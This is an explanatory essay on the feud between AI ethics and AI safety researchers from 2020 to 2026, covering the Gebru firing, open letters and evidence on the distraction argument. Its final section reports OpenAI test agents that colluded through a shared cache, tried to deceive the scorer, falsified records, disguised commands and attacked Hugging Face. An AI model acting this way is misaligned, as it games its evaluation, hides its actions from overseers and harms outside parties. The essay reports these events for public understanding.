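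The three gave their side in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though never in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove her access once she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models open to monitoring and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests. All three denied telling a journalist about problems with monitoring OpenAI's newest model.

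Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The timing of the dismissals and the choice of people look bad for OpenAI. A company punishing critics would probably cite confidentiality, but so might one whose staff really had mishandled secrets, and it could have legal reasons for keeping the details private. Wang confirms that there was a question about access to an executive's email, but makes it sound trivial. The dismissals came too late to stop METR's report on Hugging Face.

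They could still affect the next investigation. The people who wrote the letter fear that OpenAI will use the case as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. They also say that colleagues are now afraid to speak. That may be true even if OpenAI had good grounds, because nobody on the staff knows exactly what the three did wrong, so an engineer explaining a failure to an outside auditor cannot be sure which details are safe to share.

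None of this shows that the three are effective altruists, and their case would matter just as much to an ethics researcher who wanted to audit a hiring program from the inside. Donors can pay for people who don't depend on the company. Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. But unless a law gives investigators a right to see the records, they still have to ask OpenAI for them.

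## How did relations turn hostile between 2020 and 2023?

The first major dispute of these years was between AI ethics researchers and Google. Effective altruists had almost no part in it, but Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in the dispute, became one of their best-known critics two years later.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. With Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others, they wrote a paper about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. These models were growing quickly. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and by early 2021 the company's Switch-C had nearly 1.6 trillion. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), asked whether anyone had thought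 enough about the risks.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the environmental harm of large language models. An earlier study had estimated that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The people harmed by such emissions often don't benefit from the models. For example, rising seas may cover the Maldives by 2100, but nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, the language of the islands.

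They also worried about the training data. Internet text comes disproportionately from young people in rich countries, and Bender and colleagues argued that racist and misogynistic views are more common in it than in the population. If a dataset is too large for anyone to document, nobody knows what a model may have picked up from it. They also argued that a language model strings likely words together without understanding them, like the parrot in the title, but readers tend to assume that somebody meant what they are reading. They advised developers to consider the environmental impact and financial cost first, to collect no more data than they could document, and to look for alternatives to bigger models.

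None of this advice was about extinction, although a safety researcher who feared a race to build ever larger models could have welcomed it.

### Fired or resigned?

According to Simonite's reconstruction of the dispute in Wired, Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru in late November 2020 to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several members of her team. Gebru then emailed an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI division and their allies. Platformer published the full email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

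Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Then managers called her to a meeting with about two and a half hours' notice and gave her roughly a week to retract the paper. They would not say who had objected, and offered only to have her manager read her the objections from a confidential document. She told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody at Google was accountable for acting on them, and to look for ways to pressure the company from outside.

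She also sent Kacholia a list of conditions, offering to take her name off the paper if Google met them and to work out a leaving date if it did not. Google refused. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *What's going on at Google AI?*, it accepted her resignation "immediately, effective today", because parts of her email to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave staff the company's account. He wrote that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper one day before the conference deadline, and that the authors had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said the reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Dean also wrote that Gebru had demanded to know who the reviewers were and had said she would leave if Google did not tell her.

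The two accounts are largely compatible. Gebru could have told the policy staff well in advance that a paper was coming, and the reviewers could still have had only a day with the text. The two sides also mostly agree about how she left. She offered to negotiate a departure, and Google imposed one immediately because of a different email, which most people would call being fired.

Dean's scientific objection is harder to judge, because the authors kept revising the paper. The published version does discuss smaller models and more efficient training. But he had reason to distrust the carbon figures. In 2021 a team from Google and Berkeley, including Dean, recalculated the 284-tonne emissions estimate and got about 3 tonnes. Reviewers usually ask authors to correct such errors, but Google ordered a retraction and, according to Gebru, would not discuss what she could change.

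Within days, more than 1,400 people had signed a letter of support for Gebru, nearly 600 of them Google employees, according to Fortune (2020). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologized to staff, according to Desmond's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020). In February 2021 the company fired Mitchell too. It said she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data from its network, Fortune (2021) reported. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, so both sides may have been describing the same files.

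In Wired's *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020), ethics researchers Meredith Whittaker and Alex Hanna, who was on Gebru's team, argued that company-funded research can never escape the companies' power, however sincere their promises.

### Silence from the safety community

On the day Google fired Mitchell, a Google employee complained on the forum LessWrong that nobody there had written about the dismissals. In the post, *Google's Ethical AI team and AI Safety*, the employee argued that safety researchers had a selfish reason to care about the dismissals.

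If somebody works out how to align a very capable AI system, the method will probably slow development, so managers with deadlines will resist it and somebody inside the company will need enough authority to insist. The employee had hoped that the ethics team would fill this role. If that team had a workable plan and the power to impose it, the employee thought there was at least an 80 percent chance that it would do so, compared with about 30 percent for any other team. These numbers are guesses, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Google had just removed both leaders of its ethics team after a dispute that began with one academic paper, so the team was unlikely to win an argument about delaying a major product.

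Few readers took up the argument. A Microsoft employee doubted that ethics teams would help, because those teams worry that AI will make mistakes, while LessWrong's members worry that it will be too good at pursuing the wrong goal. The author answered that pursuing the wrong goal is a kind of mistake. Another reader said people were voting the post down because the dismissals had nothing to do with alignment and had become part of the "culture war". Someone else found the affair too messy and had decided to "take a deep breath and avert my eyes". The author concluded that people were keeping quiet because they feared sounding political.

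One thread is too little evidence to judge what a whole community thought, and at least one effective altruist later argued that Gebru and Mitchell deserved as much support as possible. But an ethics researcher looking for solidarity on LessWrong in early 2021 would have found very little, and could not have known whether people there were being cautious or didn't care.

### November 2022

Researchers had been urging the two communities to work together since at least 2019, so there was already some tension between them. The tension became much more public in November 2022.

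On 14 November 2022, a few days after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, Scott Aaronson spoke to the effective altruism club at the University of Texas. Aaronson is a computer scientist who usually works on quantum computing, but he was spending a year at OpenAI to work on safety. In the talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said that AI ethics and AI alignment sound like synonyms to an outsider but "are two communities that despise each other". He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, rival rebel groups in a Monty Python film. Häggström (2022) recommended the talk on his blog as far better than any of his own on the subject.

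Aaronson said that each side thought the other was missing the point, and that politics made this worse. Ethics researchers were almost all on the left, he said, while alignment researchers were often centrists or libertarians. He had been working on safety for only five months and admitted to oversimplifying. Ethics researchers could fairly complain that he had reduced years of work on courts, policing and welfare to a worry about AI "being racist or things like that". But he also criticised the alignment side. He had stayed out of the field for years because it had neither experiments nor rigorous mathematics to show people when they were wrong, which he thought risked "cult-like dynamics".

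Gebru herself attacked effective altruism on 30 November, in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She argued that the movement's money was driving the race it claimed to fear. Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others had committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015 to build AGI safely. OpenAI then released the language model GPT-3, and other companies hurried to build bigger ones, with the faults that "Stochastic Parrots" had described. Two weeks before the essay, Meta had withdrawn its model Galactica after three days because it would write articles on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Effective altruist billionaires had provided most of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in 2021, and Bankman-Fried's fund was sponsoring a safety workshop with $100,000 in prizes.

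Part of this is well supported, since effective altruists helped fund two of the leading AI companies. The claim about OpenAI's origins is weaker, because Gebru connects Musk and Thiel to the movement mainly through talks they gave at its conferences and Musk's praise for longtermism. Companies also had a simpler reason to copy GPT-3, since they expected to make money from it.

Someone reposted the essay on an effective altruism forum and suggested keeping a database of "misinformation" about the movement. One reply advised against it, arguing that intelligent people would see through "bad-faith hit-pieces" without help. Another commenter thought Gebru was wrong about the donors' motives, but that the best response was to work on the harms she described.

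OpenAI released ChatGPT on the same day as Gebru's essay.

### Why ChatGPT made the quarrel worse

Until ChatGPT was released, the two communities could mostly ignore each other. They had separate conferences and donors, and few politicians asked either of them for advice. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months, and soon ministers, senators and television producers wanted to know what was dangerous about AI. Interviews and summit agendas had room for only a few answers, so the two communities now had attention to compete for. Ethics researchers, who had been answering that question for years, saw much of the attention go to people who talked about extinction. Powerful people were suddenly willing to listen to safety researchers, who had expected ridicule.

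The two communities also began to argue through open letters. A researcher who might have agreed with half of a letter had to sign all of it or none, and the signatories' names were public.

### The pause letter

The first of these letters came two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, its next major model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter asked developers to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. Early signatories included Jaan Tallinn and other people close to effective altruism, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics.

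Musk also signed the letter, which made some people suspicious. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) described the institute as funded and advised by him, and he had registered his own AI company earlier that month. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called it "quite hilarious" to suppose that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor. He told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

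The letter's opening sentence caused a more specific quarrel. In it, the institute wrote that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, and cited twelve works in support, beginning with "Stochastic Parrots". Bender, Gebru and Mitchell had argued that language models do not understand language, and had warned against exaggerating what the models can do. Tegmark replied that citing people meant only that they endorsed that sentence, not the whole letter, but the three researchers rejected the sentence's premise.

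Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work was also on the list, did not fit neatly into either camp. Her paper discussed existential threats, including nuclear war and climate change, but she objected to the idea that AI would need human-level intelligence to pose such a danger. She argued that current AI could already make these threats worse by influencing people's decisions.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They called longtermism "a dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI systems already do. They also objected to calling these systems "digital minds", because people who think of a program as a mind may blame it instead of its makers. Their proposals for governments were closer to the institute's than their tone suggests.

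| | Future of Life Institute | Gebru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Pause for at least six months | Regulate companies to protect people's rights |
| Artificial text and images | Watermarks and other ways to trace them | The same, so that people always know what they are looking at |
| Company responsibility | Liability for harm, with outside audits | Accountability for what products do, with disclosure of training data and model design |
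| Who should decide | Not "unelected tech leaders" | The people most affected, such as migrants, artists and gig workers |

Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. The institute had asked in it whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda", which is close to one of the three harms Gebru and colleagues listed. But they were right that the letter did not mention exploited workers or the use of artists' work without permission.

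They also noticed a footnote that gave eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused. "Potentially" was a careless word, since eugenics had led governments to sterilise people by force, but the institute evidently meant that society had been right to stop.

No leading laboratory paused. Bristow and colleagues write that the exchange brought the tension between the two communities to wider attention.

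### Hinton and the extinction statement

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. A CNN interviewer asked him about people who had raised concerns at Google before him, including Gebru. Hinton replied that their concerns were different from his and not "as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

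Anyone who thinks an AI takeover is a real possibility would probably rank the dangers as Hinton did. But Gebru had lost her job over her concerns, and Hinton, then at Google, had not publicly taken her side. Whittaker complained that he had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they were taking real risks. Hinton later told Rolling Stone, in a passage Häggström quotes, that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently", though he still considered them the less serious threat.

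On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed it, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement made no proposals, so people who disagreed about which policies to adopt could still support it.

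Safety researchers were greatly relieved that some of the most famous people in the field had now raised the subject together. Someone quoted in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an early version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, described a taboo under which "you'll be mocked and treated like a crazy person" for raising it.

Many ethics researchers were suspicious because the executives had signed a warning about a technology they were building as fast as they could, and the statement did not commit them to doing anything differently. A week earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law, though he took this back within days. Talk of extinction may keep lawmakers away from a company's present products, and Bristow and colleagues point out that it also makes the technology sound powerful, which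 attracts investors and staff. These benefits gave the executives a motive, but they do not show that the executives were insincere. Nor do they explain why the statement was also signed by Hinton, who had just resigned from Google, and by academics with nothing to sell.

### Bletchley

The safety side's biggest political success of 2023 was the international AI Safety Summit, which the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November to discuss the most capable AI models, especially the dangers of misuse and loss of control. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration along with the European Union.

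Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, human rights groups and academics, sent Sunak an open letter. They called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, such as people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm or whose postcode counts against them when they apply for a loan. They also objected that AI companies had places at a small, closed meeting while most of the people affected by AI did not.

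Some ethics researchers were invited to the summit. The guests included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, and the countries mentioned fairness, bias and privacy in their declaration. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, came to London for the summit and argued the critics' case in a speech there. She asked whether it was not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm threw him off his health plan. But Sunak had built the agenda around the safety community's concerns, and the invitations and the declaration's wording did not change it.

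### What each side resented

By this time both communities had many complaints, which Bristow and colleagues collected. Ethics researchers felt ignored and patronised. They had warned about discrimination and surveillance for years while struggling for money and attention, and some had lost jobs over it. Now companies that had punished such critics were paying for research on the safety side's concerns. People on the safety side had dismissed the ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues" or a fight over status, and some had gloated about their own press coverage. Ethics researchers also saw the safety community as a closed circle of well-off, highly educated white men who could overlook discrimination because they were unlikely to suffer it.

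Safety researchers felt that their critics insulted them instead of answering their arguments. Critics had called their concerns a fetish, a pseudo-religion and "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a company's boasts as warnings. Some said the whole agenda came from eugenics, a charge that Gebru and Émile Torres later developed under the acronym TESCREAL. Safety researchers also thought that, if AI might escape human control, working only on bias meant attending to a minor problem while ignoring a potential catastrophe.

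Some of these complaints are better supported than others. Bristow and colleagues withheld the source of the "pet issues" remark to protect individuals, so nobody else can check who said it or in what context. Another complaint, that the safety side had invented a story about an AI system trying to kill its operator, is probably misdirected. A story like that spread in 2023 after an American Air Force colonel described a simulated drone attacking its operator. He later said it was only a thought experiment.

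Häggström found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, though he had expected them from both sides. The safety researchers he talked to hardly ever objected to ethics work itself. He belongs to the safety side, but he may well be right. However, people who already have the prime minister's attention have little reason to ask others to step back. Häggström was also looking at what people had written, and the ethics side's oldest complaint was that safety researchers had ignored them, which leaves very little written evidence.

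Bristow and colleagues believe that journalists and social media exaggerated the conflict. Their own lists rely heavily on news stories, blogs and social media posts, where an angry person is more likely to leave a record than a friendly one. Some of the bad feeling may have come from different manners. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* cites reports of safety researchers going to ethics conferences and asking people directly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. Such bluntness may be normal among safety researchers, but it felt like an interrogation to the ethics researchers.

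## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

In 2023 many ethics researchers called warnings of extinction from AI a distraction. Their distraction argument is that attention to extinction risk takes attention, money or political will from harms that AI causes now. Joy Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". An editorial in *Nature* made a similar complaint, and so did Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. Safety researchers usually replied that there was room for both worries, but at first hardly anyone on either side offered evidence.

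The argument combines several claims, any of which could be true without the others. People who hear about extinction may worry less about discrimination. Newspapers may give extinction space they would otherwise have given to wrongful arrests. Donors may redirect their grants, legislators may write laws about future models instead of present ones, and researchers may switch topics. A survey can measure whether people worry less about discrimination, but not whether donors have redirected their grants.

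Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms only when it takes up more attention than it brings to AI overall. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, until warnings about extinction persuade it to hold eight on that subject. If it still holds only ten in total, two are left for present harms. If the warnings lead it to hold 20, there are 12 for present harms, more than before. The total is more or less fixed for a researcher's week or the agenda of a two-day summit, but there is no obvious limit on how much the public can worry about AI.

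### What doom headlines did to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

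The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The first asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem was with how bad it would be, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study asked all three questions.

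The table shows how much the doom headlines changed the average answer. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
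| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
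| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted people from present harms. The third study found only a weaker effect on beliefs about immediate harm, which could be due to chance.

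Only one result favours the distraction argument: the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third study, the same question showed a small rise. Given the size of that rise and its uncorrected p-value of 0.45, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But the third study had no British participants, so it can't rule out that Britons reacted differently.

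People in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. That is surprising if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps they had already given job losses an eight or a nine, which left little room on a ten-point scale for anything worse.

The bigger limitation is that people can rate both discrimination and extinction highly, while a legislator with limited time has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and petition signatures, which are closer to a real choice, but they judged the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through years of news about AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments count against a simple version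 of the argument about individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the paper by admitting that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and thought the argument was wrong about groups that lobby on policy as well as about individual opinion.

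### Newspapers, searches and grants

Extinction takes up less of the news than critics of extinction talk might expect. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted AI coverage from 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Societal risks were the most common, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental ones. In the United States, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found little coverage of the safety and failures of AI systems, and right-leaning outlets' coverage of these topics focused on mass harm and extinction. However, Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes.

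Extinction's small share of the coverage makes large-scale crowding out less likely, but a single total can't show whether coverage of present harms fell as talk of extinction grew. Both news studies also came out before September 2026, when warnings of extinction dominated AI news. Counting stories about welfare algorithms before and after that month would be a much better test.

In late 2023, an AI governance worker who admitted to being closer to the safety side than the ethics side looked for displacement in several other places, including Google searches since January 2022. The analysis estimated how interest in 14 topics, people and organisations changed when interest in extinction risk rose, controlling for interest in AI generally. In ten cases it could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose, while searches for copyright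 and "AI ethics" fell, the latter by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies).

The author mentioned copyright as a possible exception but not "AI ethics", even though searches for that term fell, as the distraction argument predicts. Neither result proves much, and the author called the evidence weak. If novelists sued an AI company in a month with little extinction news, for example, searches for copyright would rise for a reason the model doesn't account for.

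The author also found that well-known ethics researchers gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the extinction debate as before it, and that their organisations were still winning grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. A foundation may take many months to approve a grant, so it might have decided on this one before the statement. But the much larger Humanity AI coalition followed in 2025, so there is no sign that foundations lost interest.

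Nobody can observe what donors would have funded without talk of extinction. But Coefficient Giving, the safety side's largest donor, chose AI risk by comparing it with causes such as global health, so its safety grants probably took more money from bed nets than from audits of hiring software. Competition with work on present harms is more plausible for public money, such as the British government's spending on its AI taskforce.

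Researchers' time is harder to trace. The main ethics conferences have grown since 2020, but safety research has grown faster. Some students who chose safety might otherwise have joined an ethics group, and a count of papers would not show this. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts that resources are limited. It argues that this is a reason to study both kinds of risk together, because separate groups of specialists are inefficient.

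People on the safety side sometimes make a comparison with environmentalism, saying that nobody calls climate change a distraction from overfishing. The author of the 2023 analysis wasn't convinced, because few environmentalists care only about present harms, and those few do complain that climate change gets all the attention.

### Laws, summits and what officials overlook

The best evidence that policymakers can attend to both extinction risk and present harms is the executive order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023, after months of talk about extinction. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

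The British summit at Bletchley that November is better evidence for the ethics side. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise problems such as bias, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. That is a sensible division of labour if those bodies do address these problems.

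*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the claim about legislation into three questions: whether politicians are in fact concentrating on future AI, whether talk of extinction caused that, and whether it would stop them from dealing with present harms. It concludes that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". However, it relies partly on the 2023 analysis, so the two don't independently confirm each other. A claim can also lack support because too little research has been done on it.

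Some researchers think talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by shaping how officials define the problem, which a count of bills would not show. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that stories about AI risk limit what governments decide and do. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in the review on anthropomorphism, argue that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. In the Netherlands, for example, the rules on repayment caused much of the harm to families. An official who thinks of AI risk as something a model might do in a laboratory would have no reason to examine those rules. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a test would require a comparison with governments that had never heard such stories.

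A House of Lords committee also took the possibility seriously, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, although it would not rule out a catastrophe. The paper adds that the argument about present and future harm leaves out much of the world, and mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments covered only Americans and Britons, so they cannot address that criticism.

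Much of this dispute comes from a disagreement about probability. A nurse who leaves a patient with a broken wrist to treat a heart attack has not been distracted. Likewise, whether it is wasteful to take money from hiring audits to prevent a catastrophe depends on how likely the catastrophe is. For this reason, the 2023 analysis concludes that arguing about distraction is unimportant and that people should argue about the risks themselves.

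### Is doom an advertisement?

Critics also argue that warnings of extinction help companies sell AI and attract investors and staff. A company that says its model is powerful enough to end civilisation also implies that the model can handle ordinary business tasks, such as accounting.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue more broadly in their book *The AI Con* that doomers and boosters are "two sides of the same coin" (passages reprinted in Bender, Hanna and Muldowney 2026, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*). They say both groups believe that AI development is inevitable, that the technology will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will be beneficial in the end if people handle it well. Arguments between the two groups therefore leave out anyone who doubts that the technology will work as promised or who would rather not have it.

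The description fits some people very well, such as Dario Amodei. He has written that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. The description fits people who want to stop AI development much less well. Someone who campaigns to ban superintelligence does not think it is inevitable, and may not expect it to turn out well for anyone.

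An executive who warns of a danger only to raise money might still be right about it. But if someone profits from a claim, that is a good reason to look for evidence from people who do not.

### The warnings of September 2026

Many warnings about AI came at once in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

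Four days later Amodei published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) could take over the internet. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei and Altman also promised to let outside evaluators into their companies.

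Many critics saw talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney told anxious readers that politicians were falling for a story that served the big technology companies. They also recommended a Wired interview in which Timnit Gebru said the doom talk was "meant to distract us".

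Some investors were just as suspicious, although they wanted less regulation. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said the warnings were otherwise "just another bid for regulatory capture". Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

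The warnings had mixed results as advertising. AI shares fell that week, as Lennard acknowledged. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, a statement that could discourage investors. But Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November and broke records, so the warnings evidently didn't deter its investors. They may have been impressed by the warnings or may simply have expected profits. Coxon had less to gain than the executives, since he was giving up a job in the industry.

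If the warnings were meant to keep legislators away from AI, they worked badly. Members of Congress begged the Speaker to keep the House in session so that they could act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that the companies might be trying to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms, which seems a likelier motive than selling software. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, shares the critics' view that companies profit from predictions of apocalypse, but calls it good news that the latest alarm got lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. By then, a bipartisan safety bill had stalled, while states and cities were acting on their own.

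The left-wing magazine *The Nation* published the most direct reply to the sceptics, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). Futrelle argued that people should fear AI and that governments should regulate it aggressively. He compared the summer's accidents to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one can assume there are more.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The most important of those accidents was the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI revealed in July. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden string of characters, called a flag. By mistake, some of the exercises were impossible to solve using the flaw provided.

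OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, which did not keep its users apart. Some agents detected the others' activity there. One began leaving messages by creating folders in the store's cache, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the folders as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

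The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise without solving it. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So hundreds of them began looking for ways to trick the scorer, replace the software they were supposed to attack, or alter the records. One agent acted as an organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort on 11 July, and about 700 agents took part. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

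OpenAI had never put in place the check that the agents were trying to defeat, and METR thinks they could have passed by handing in the flags they had calculated. The agents did falsify some records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained a command disguised as a different one, always on a small scale.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that some of its decisions about wording were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators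 in future.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described this kind of behaviour in 2016, with the imaginary robot that switches off its camera to collect its reward. The agents' only goal was to pass a test, but in pursuing it they attacked a company unconnected with the exercise and hid what they had done. Safety researchers had long argued that an ordinary goal could produce dangerous behaviour, and now they had a real example.

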